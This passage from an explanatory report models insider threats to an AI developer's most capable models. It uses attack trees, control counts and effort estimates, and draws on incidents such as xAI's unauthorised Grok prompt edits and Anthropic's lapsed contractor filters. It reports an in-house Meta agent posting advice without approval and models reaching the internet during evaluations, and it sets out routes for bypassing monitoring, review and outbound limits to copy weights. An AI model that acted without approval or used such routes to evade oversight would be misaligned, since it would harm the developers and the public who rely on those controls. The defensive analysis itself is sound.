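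Double counting costs makes a system look safer than it is, but errors in combining probabilities can make it look either safer or less safe. If c1, c3 and c5 each have an independent 50% chance of failing, an insider who needs all three to fail has a 12.5% chance of success, but counting c5 twice gives 6.25%. Treating routes that share a step as independent makes the system look less safe, as it did with {c1, c5} and {c4, c5}. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with five such routes, where this error raises the calculated chance of success from 48% to 76%.

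Writing out the routes as sets avoids this error too, but larger trees may have too many routes for that. Analysts then have other methods:

- **Binary decision diagrams** turn the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about the controls and merge any parts that repeat. In the example with a, b and c, the analyst can ask about b first. If the attacker has defeated b, the goal is complete at a cost of 2. If not, the attacker needs both a and c, at a cost of 7. Since no path through the diagram asks about the same control twice, no path can charge for it twice.
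- **Bayesian networks** give each event a probability that depends on the events leading to it, so several later events can depend on one shared step without the analyst treating them as independent. They can't contain loops, which are common in privilege graphs. For example, the administrator of one machine may be able to take over a second machine, and the second machine's administrator may be able to take over the first. Homer and colleagues designed their own method to handle these loops, so that a privilege never raises its own probability.

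Both methods can be slow. Finding the attack that takes the least effort is NP-hard when branches share controls, and a decision diagram can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, who survey more than 30 methods in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, are fairly optimistic that the work stays manageable in practice.

### Watching a real network for a year

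Correct arithmetic alone doesn't determine how to summarise a whole graph in one number. In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche of LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, compared four ways of doing so on a working Unix network with about 700 users. Their software checked the network every day for 13 kinds of weakness and built a privilege graph from the results, giving them 385 graphs. The attacker in each graph was an ordinary registered user, and the two targets were the root account, which controls the whole system, and the administrators' group. The researchers left the weaknesses alone to see how the four measures responded to ordinary changes.

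The researchers gave each step in the graph a success rate λ. The chance of completing the step with effort e is 1 − exp(−λe), so the mean effort is 1/λ. They used four levels of difficulty, with mean efforts of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If several steps are open to the attacker, the mean effort before one of them succeeds is 1 divided by the sum of their rates, and easier steps are more likely to succeed first. From this, they calculated the mean effort to failure, the average effort an attacker spends before reaching the target.

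The result depends on what the attacker remembers. Under the total-memory assumption, the attacker can return to any step passed over earlier, while a memoryless attacker considers only the steps that the newest privileges have opened up.

Suppose the only path to a target has two steps with a mean effort of 10 each, so the mean effort to failure is 20. Someone then creates a second path, with a first step of 10 and a second step of 1,000. With total memory, the mean effort falls slightly, to about 19.8, because the attacker has one more option. Without memory, half of all attackers start on the second path and never turn back. The mean effort therefore rises to 510, which makes the network look about 25 times safer even though it has a new weakness.

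This also happened on the real network, though less dramatically:

| Change | Target | Number of paths | Mean effort, memoryless | Mean effort, total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995: one user's file settings exposed nearly 600 others to attack | Administrators' group | +3,445 | +108% | Too complex to compute |
| October 1995: a user let everyone edit a file that controls access to his account | Root | +2 | −8% | −27% |
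| The same change | Administrators' group | +1 | +13% | −5% |
| March 1996: several direct attacks on root became possible for everyone, while some older weaknesses disappeared | Root | 0 | −98% | −98% |

The total-memory measure tracked changes in security best. It fell whenever a single new weakness appeared, as it should. But the software couldn't compute it when there were too many paths, so it was missing for most of the year for the administrators' group and after some of the worst mistakes. The memoryless measure was easier to compute and responded to most of the important events, though sometimes in the wrong direction. Ortalo and colleagues therefore recommend investigating any large change in it, up or down.

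The number of paths changed constantly and would have caused many false alarms, yet it didn't change for root in March 1996. The shortest path, the one with the least total effort, changed only three times in the whole period, including the drop in March. The control count is a similar measure, so a company should expect it to reveal a few serious changes and miss gradual decay.

The researchers also objected to the shortest path because an attacker could find it only by knowing the whole graph, and learning that would require already having everyone's privileges. This objection is weaker for an AI company's staff. The invented company's identity administrator, for example, can see much of the graph as part of the job.

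Accounts differ on how long the experiment lasted. The laboratory's report gives 13 months, from June 1995 to July 1996, which fits the 385 daily graphs. The later journal article, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche, 1999), gives "nearly two years". The most likely explanation is that monitoring continued after the first report. The laboratory's slides, including *From Dependability to Security* (Deswarte, 2006), kept the 13-month figure. The number of machines also varies, from "more than a hundred" in the report to 200 or 300 in different sets of slides. The results in the table come from the 13-month period and don't depend on the number of machines.

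The experiment showed how the measures respond to known weaknesses, but real attacks were too rare to test whether the measures predict them. Deswarte and Powell, in *Approches développées au LAAS*, add that the measures can't compare different systems. The invented company could use its effort values to compare its security with last month's, but not with a competitor's.

### Where the estimates come from

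Most effort values are expert guesses. Ortalo and colleagues called their own difficulty levels "rather arbitrary", and ten years after the monitoring ended, Deswarte still listed arbitrary values as an open problem. Experts can probably estimate small steps more accurately than whole attacks, which is one reason to use a tree. An engineer can say roughly how carefully a colleague reviews configuration changes, but would struggle to estimate the chance that someone obtains unrestricted use of the model this year.

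Incident data would be better, but there is little of it for targeted attacks. Buldas and colleagues point out that these attacks differ from victim to victim, may happen only once and often stay secret because companies don't like to disclose them. Decoy computers that record what intruders do can supply some data. In *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche proposed using decoys to study attackers' behaviour but did not expect them to yield plausible figures for effort or rates of attack. Decoys on the internet would reveal even less about a company's own staff.

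A company can also measure effort in test exercises. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments that tried to do this. If a tester gets past the review of serving configuration in three days, the company knows that a similarly skilled person could do it that quickly. A failed test is less informative. Under the exponential formula that the LAAS researchers used, 30 days of work without success gives 95% confidence only that the mean effort is above 10 days. Testers also have permission, so they don't risk their jobs as a real insider would.

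### When to use ranges or rankings

A single value is good enough if every plausible alternative would lead to the same decision. Otherwise, the analyst should give a range. Suppose each of the company's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of two. For the signing engineer, defeating c6 would take between 7.5 and 30 days, and defeating c4 and c5 would take between 5 and 20. These ranges overlap so much that the company can't be sure which route takes less effort and should look at both.

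Some comparisons hold despite the uncertainty. Both {c4, c5} and {c2, c3, c5} include monitoring (c5), so any error in its estimate affects them equally. The analyst only has to compare c4, at 8 days or less, with c2 and c3, at 12.5 days or more. Retraining the model is therefore harder for an ordinary researcher than changing the serving configuration, whichever values in these ranges are correct.

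If experts can't agree on ranges, they may still agree on a ranking. ANSSI's *Évaluer la vraisemblance des scenarios operationnels*, a method sheet from the French cybersecurity agency, treats the likelihood of an attack as a measure of how feasible it is and as an aid to decisions. A ranking can serve that purpose, but the analyst can't add ranks, because two "easy" controls don't necessarily equal one "moderate" control. A scale in powers of ten, like the one LAAS used, avoids most of this difficulty because the hardest control on a route largely determines the total. For example, a route with efforts of 10, 10 and 1,000 has a total effort of 1,020.

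### How AI changes the effort values

Effort values go out of date as people discover and fix flaws, and AI systems are speeding this up by doing work that used to require a skilled person. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long a cybersecurity task would take a human expert and whether a model can complete it without help. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown roughly sixfold a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than the trend.

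These figures are uncertain. Experts had timed little more than a third of the tasks, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. AISI also limited how much text the models could process on each task, so the figures understate their ability. In a separate test, a later version of Mythos Preview completed simulated attacks on two small company networks, in 6 of 10 attempts on one and 3 of 10 on the other. The attacker in these simulations already had access to the network, as an insider would. But nobody was defending the networks, so the results are weak evidence about getting past active monitoring.

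The effort a route requires may also fall suddenly as AI models improve. While the best models can't do a task, an insider needs the expertise to do it or help from someone who has that expertise. Once a model can do the task reliably, the insider may need only a few hours and some computing time. If the company reviews its effort estimates once a year, it could miss the change for months.

Controls that depend on another person's consent should hold their value better. In the invented company, c1 to c4 require somebody's approval, while c5 and c6 are mainly technical. Suppose AI cuts the effort of defeating the technical controls to a tenth and leaves the approvals unchanged:

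| Role | Control count | Cheapest route at present | Cheapest route with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher | 2 | {c4, c5}: 10 days | {c4, c5}: 4.6 days |
| Red-team researcher | 1 | {c5}: 6 days | {c5}: 0.6 days |
| Signing engineer | 1 | {c4, c5}: 10 days | {c6}: 1.5 days |

The control counts stay the same, but the ordinary researcher now faces almost half of the original obstacle, and the red-team researcher only a tenth. The signing engineer's lowest-effort route also changes, so the company would now have to strengthen the outbound limit first.

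Consent offers less protection if someone can get around the software that enforces it. Each approval is an OR, because a person can either persuade the approver or bypass the approval system. Suppose obtaining the second signature takes 20 days of persuasion and bypassing the system takes 100 days of technical work. The OR rule takes the lower figure, so c2 is 20. If AI cuts the technical work to 10 days, c2 falls to 10, however careful the signatory is. The company should estimate the two efforts separately and update the technical one more often.

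## Checking the model against reality and reporting it

### A forgotten server

Suppose an engineer at the invented company remembers a server that the research department set up last year for a speed test. The server still holds a copy of the helpful-only model, and nobody connected it to the access list or the monitoring. The only obstacle is that the compute team must approve any job on it (c3), so the list of routes gains {c3}.

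| Role | Control count before | Control count with the server |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Red-team researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Security engineer | 1 | 1 |
| Identity administrator | 1 | 0 |
| Chief executive, if nobody obeys | 2 | 1 |

The identity administrator can already get past c3 by editing the directory, so no remaining control stops that role. The ordinary researcher now needs one helper instead of two, and about 5 days of work instead of 10. To close every route by strengthening controls, the company would have to make three of them unbeatable (c3, c5 and either c2 or c6), although wiping the server would be much easier.

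An overlooked route can only make the count too high, like the forgotten window in the example of the two houses. Forgetting a control can only make it too low. For example, if the analyst had missed that researchers also needed a second approval to reach the server's part of the network, the ordinary researcher's true count would still be 2.

Anthropic's contractor platforms were an omission of this kind. According to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news report, Anthropic did not treat the platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, although their filters were off at the time. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* quotes the company as concluding that it is now more likely to have other, similar problems that it does not know about. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the chemical and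 biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible". That seems the right response, because missing one route is evidence that the search may have missed others.

To find missing routes, the analyst can start from the weights instead of the official service. The company lists every machine that has ever stored a copy, including backups and test machines, and checks which controls, if any, prevent each role from accessing it. Invoices are useful for checking the list because they can reveal forgotten servers that the company still pays for.

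If two people list the routes separately, the overlap gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose one finds four routes and the other finds three, with two on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's routes. If the second person also found half of all the routes, there are about six, one more than the five on the combined list. This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that every route is equally easy to find. But a route through a forgotten server is hard for both people to find, so the real number is probably higher.

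### Controls that have lapsed

On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the biological-weapons filters were documented but not running. Because logging was also off, an analyst checking for alerts would have seen none, whether or not anyone had misused the platforms.

The company could test for this by taking a harmless request that the control should catch, sending it through every system that can reach the model, and checking that the request was blocked and the block was recorded. Outside systems need the same test. Reuters reports that Anthropic blamed a misconfigured third-party environment for three incidents in which its models reached the internet during security evaluations.

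Permissions can also change after the analyst exports them. Futurism's *Panic Stations* describes an incident at Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent about a technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could access large amounts of sensitive company and user data they weren't approved to see.

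A weekly export taken at a random moment would have had about a 1% chance of falling within those two hours, and a daily export about 8%. A log of permission changes would be much better, because the analyst could recalculate the counts after each change and report the lowest value since the last report along with the current one. A short lapse in the access list (c1) wouldn't by itself give anyone thirty days of use, but a short lapse in the outbound limit (c6) might be long enough to copy the weights.

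An old analysis can also be too pessimistic. Anthropic's August risk report covered the period to 15 July. By 31 August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, and that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. A control against accidents may not stop someone trying to get past it, so an analyst would need to test it before counting it as a barrier to any insider.

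Some changes are too gradual to register as events. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study how a developer could lose control of the AI agents it uses internally. They describe a pattern in which permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of changes grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, so the controls weaken together. They worked from public documents and did not confirm that this happens at any company. The invented company could check for this pattern by counting its permission exceptions each quarter and noting how old they are.

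### The change to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, someone got past a review step much like the invented company's c4. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat published in full, somebody made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every request, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

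xAI promised three remedies. It would publish the prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person or explain how the change got through.

The same kind of failure had occurred three months earlier. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Grok had briefly censored answers saying Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee for pushing a prompt change without approval. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI gave much the same explanation both times.

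The promise to make unreviewed changes impossible suggests that some employees had been able to make them. For those employees, review was a rule that the software did not enforce. An analyst who drew the attack tree from xAI's written procedures would have counted the review as a barrier. An export showing who could write to the live prompt might have revealed the problem, and after February there was good reason to look.

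Changing a prompt falls well short of unrestricted use, since it may leave the model's refusals and the monitoring in place. The Grok case is also a poor guide to how quickly a company would notice misuse. Thousands of people could see Grok's strange replies, but an insider's private use of a model would leave no such public sign. Publishing the prompts helps only if the company runs the published version.

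xAI does not appear to have disclosed another unauthorised prompt change since then. But it did loosen a safeguard by its own decision. HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας*, which relays an investigation by the Washington Post, says that the company relaxed its filters on sexual content despite internal warnings about legal and ethical risks. Nobody had to bypass a review to do that.

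Other developers have rewritten their own rules too. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. According to KQED, the latest edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached red lines. A company's access rules are separate from such promises but can change in the same way.

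For each control, the analyst should therefore ask which document requires it, who can amend that document, and how much notice others get of a change. If the invented company's chief executive can approve a policy that removes the second signature (c2), only the outbound limit remains on the copying route, and the chief executive's count falls from 2 to 1. A notice period wouldn't restore the count, but it would give the board time to object.

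### When an alert comes too late

Some controls, such as usage monitoring, do not block anything themselves. They count only if somebody can respond before the insider reaches the goal:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the insider needs

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Copying them out at 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours, so a security team that checks its alerts every morning has a good chance of stopping the transfer. At 10 gigabits per second, it takes 27 minutes, which is less than the 30-minute monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues point to in developers' public documents. An alert about outbound data is therefore useful only while the cap on transfer speed holds, so an analyst shouldn't count the alert and the cap as independent controls.

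Response time is usually measured from when a company learns of an incident, which can hide slow detection. Anthropic contained the contractors' misuse of an API key within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Clubic reports that the access had been open for several weeks and that the company learned of it from an outsider. The analyst should measure from the start of the misuse to its end, even if the start has to be reconstructed from old logs.

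In the invented company, noticing and responding are both parts of c5, so they add only one to the count. An insider defeats the control if either part fails. The company should test both together by having a colleague misuse the model under supervision, without warning the people who read the alerts.

Detection that comes too late to stop misuse may still deter it. An engineer who expects the company to find out next month may never start. Deterrence affects how likely an attempt is, but it doesn't add a barrier for someone who no longer cares about being caught.

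### How well people build these models

Experiments suggest that attack trees are a reasonable choice for finding threats. Researchers have compared them with misuse cases, which describe in words and simple diagrams how someone could abuse a system. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports an experiment with practitioners at their workplace. They tended to find more threats with attack trees, as students had in two earlier experiments. Misuse cases led people to find more threats from the early stages of a system's development.

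The advantage isn't certain. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a review of these experiments, reports that the difference in one comparison was not statistically significant. In a related experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods* (Paci, 2013) found that a visual method was better for identifying threats, while a textual one was slightly better for working out what security a system needs. A company might reasonably use a diagram to show the routes and text to describe how to fix them.

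The number of attack scenarios found can vary more between people than between methods. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) describes an experiment on internet-connected devices. One group drew ordinary data flow diagrams, which show how information moves through a system, and the other used a version with extra elements. People in the first group found between 2 and 74 attack scenarios, with an average of 45. People in the second found between 2 and 182, with an average of 69. The averages for relevant scenarios alone were 27 and 50, a large and statistically significant difference.

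These results make it hard to accept that attack trees cover every entry point, the reason one expert in *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021) gave for using them. Other practitioners in the same study combined several methods, despite the extra time, because each gave a different view of a system's weaknesses. Sonderen's participants complained that a worked example in the manual had steered them too much in one direction. The invented company should therefore ask a new analyst to draw a tree before seeing last year's.

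All these experiments measured how many threats or nodes people produced, or how others judged the results. A control count depends on whether the analyst finds the route with the fewest controls. Someone could list 182 long routes, miss the forgotten server and get the ordinary researcher's count wrong, while a colleague who listed only {c3} would get it right. Nobody seems to have tested how often analysts find the shortest route. Evidence from privilege graphs doesn't answer this, since Heat-ray's figures came from a single organisation.

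*ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system that reads source code and uses several AI agents to draft attack trees with suggested defences. In its evaluation, the system generated 240 attack steps, and a panel scored its defences at 0.68. The developers had no similar system to compare it with, so these figures are only a baseline. Source code also rarely shows that a researcher could ask a friend on the compute team for approval, or that the chief executive can replace the safety lead.

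Hired attackers provide a different kind of evidence because they test whether a control works. METR's three-week exercise against Anthropic's monitoring found vulnerabilities in what an attack tree would show as a single leaf. Anthropic has also given American and British government institutes ongoing access to its systems to look for weaknesses in its safeguards, and it says their findings have led to improvements. But the published accounts are too general to show which routes a diagram would have missed.

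A successful exercise proves that a route exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the testers may have run out of time or never tried the right server. The invented company could give its testers the list of routes for half of the exercise and withhold it for the other half. The first half would test the controls on the listed routes, and the second would give the testers a chance to find a route that isn't on the list.

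### Looking at control as an activity

Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees for their study. They argue that fault trees trace an accident to the failure of individual parts, and so miss hazards that arise when every part works as its designers intended. One method they used instead was Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers developed for complex systems such as aircraft.

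An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. For each command, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe and works out what might cause that.

In the invented company, the security team can cut off a user's access when the monitoring raises an alert. STPA would prompt the analyst to consider four ways for this to go wrong:

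| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | An engineer assumes that an alert came from a planned test |
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | The team cuts off an innocent researcher and hesitates the next time |
| It comes too late | The team needs a manager's consent, and the manager is on a flight |
| It ends too soon | The team restores access before learning how the person got it |

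In all four examples, each person behaves understandably and no one attacks the monitoring software. A tree could include all four as ways to defeat c5. The objection is mainly that trees lead analysts to ask "how could someone defeat this control?", and an analyst who asks that will tend to think of technical attacks.

STPA doesn't produce a number, so it can't show whether the identity administrator faces fewer barriers than a researcher. It also depends on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw different structures and find different hazards. The two methods work best together. The company can use the tree to find the pairs of controls that would close every route, {c2, c5} and {c5, c6}, then apply STPA to those three controls, where an unnoticed weakness would matter most.

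Carlucci and colleagues' method for studying gradual drift is less suitable for studying insiders because it assumes that people are doing their best in imperfect conditions. It can explain how a review becomes careless, but it doesn't account for someone who waits for that to happen.

### Writing the report

A board can't interpret "the control count is 2" without knowing what the analyst counted. A short report for the invented company, after it has wiped the server, might contain:

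| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Thirty days' use of either model, on any computer, without refusals or filters and without monitoring leading anyone to stop it |
| Date | Permissions as of 1 October, with the lowest counts since 1 July |
| Roles | Five, excluding contractors and the safety lead |
| Routes | {c1, c5}, {c4, c5}, {c2, c3, c5}, {c2, c6} and, until its removal in September, {c3} |
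| Dependencies | c1 to c4 use one directory, and the security team operates c2 and c5 |
| Current counts | Ordinary researcher at most 2, identity administrator at most 1 |
| Lowest counts in the period | Ordinary researcher at most 1, identity administrator 0 |
| Tests | The last date on which someone tested each control, and the result |

An analyst can show that a researcher's count is at most 2 by pointing to one route with two controls. Showing that it is at least 2 would require proof that no route with fewer controls exists anywhere in the company, which nobody can provide. The upper limit is wrong only if the route contains another barrier that the analyst overlooked.

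IAPS recommends that developers present the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions, state their uncertainty and explain why they left out any evidence. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap. The invented company's report should include a sentence explaining why contractors are missing or, better, count them separately.

IAPS also proposes that a developer send the regulator a full update within 14 days if new evidence seriously undermines its argument that internal use is safe. The forgotten server would surely count as such evidence. Otherwise, IAPS proposes a report every three months, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

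Someone other than the analyst should compare the report with the company's records. Anthropic did an unusual version of this when it asked its Mythos 5 model to review the misalignment section of the August risk report, with access to much of the company's internal chat, confidential documents and source code. Clubic reports that the review took 24 minutes. The model called the section honest and broadly accurate but judged one passage more reassuring than the facts supported. According to the Russian report, it also objected that the section left out the most informative incident, and Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A company's own model isn't an independent auditor, but a reviewer with access to internal records can find omissions that someone reading only the finished report can't.

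### Who should see the map

The finished list of routes would help an attacker, because most employees know only their own team's systems and the list combines what the teams know. Reading it gives a person no new permissions, so their control count stays the same, but they may need much less effort to plan an attack. The model should therefore include the analysts among its roles, and the company should record who has a copy of the list.

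Secrecy also has drawbacks. If only the security team sees the analysis, nobody else can point out that a route is missing or that the team operates too many of the controls. A chief executive who controlled the only copy could suppress an unwelcome count.

Anthropic faced a related choice about whether to tell users about its safeguards. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, the company had given Claude a hidden safeguard, which could be narrowly targeted and so interfered with few legitimate requests. After complaints in June 2026, it decided that users should know about such safeguards, even though visible ones are easier to bypass and it would have to block more harmless work to compensate. The case supports telling people that a safeguard exists and why, but gives much less support for publishing the shortest way around it.

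Carlucci and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the public sees totals or redacted indicators and a designated auditor gets the full data in confidence. IAPS similarly wants insider-threat material in a confidential annex, and adds that developers should consider whether misbehaving AI systems could read what they publish.

For the invented company, the public version could give the goal, the date, the method and the auditor's name. It should probably omit counts by role, since a foreign intelligence service could use them to decide whom to recruit. The company could describe a route after closing it, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms. The analyst should send the full report directly to the board, without the chief executive editing it first.

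### What the law requires and outsiders can check

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have substantially the same text. IAPS explains that each requires frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers must consider whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company, and report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Under SB 53, they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer a serious injury.

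Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards. A company whose chief executive had a control count of zero could apparently comply if it had never promised a higher count.

Whether a company has kept a safety commitment can depend on how the commitment is worded. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests. A company that promises at least two controls for every role should define "control" precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether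 it has kept the promise.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to calling for the information needed to count controls by role. Its signatories undertake to protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out, and to describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. The code binds only its signatories, and the EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly settle whether purely internal use is covered. Neither the code nor the two state laws call for the count itself, and it can't be calculated from a list of security measures without knowing who can switch each one off.

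That information is mostly missing from public documents. Carlucci and colleagues found enough published material to draw a plausible control structure for a typical developer, including fairly full descriptions of access controls, monitoring and code review. But the documents didn't name who maintains the access policy, who assesses catastrophic risk, who reports incidents, or who can pause or restrict a deployment, though they did name someone who can expand one. The researchers stress that companies may have assigned these duties without saying so.

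One recommendation is that auditors get regular figures on how much activity the monitoring covers, how long it takes to act on an alert, and how many exceptions to permissions exist and how old they are. Current regulation generally doesn't require such figures. Outsiders can already compare two versions of a published policy and see that a promise has disappeared. But they would need the company's own records to find out whether the compute team has ever refused a training job, or whether anyone could have bypassed its approval on a given day.
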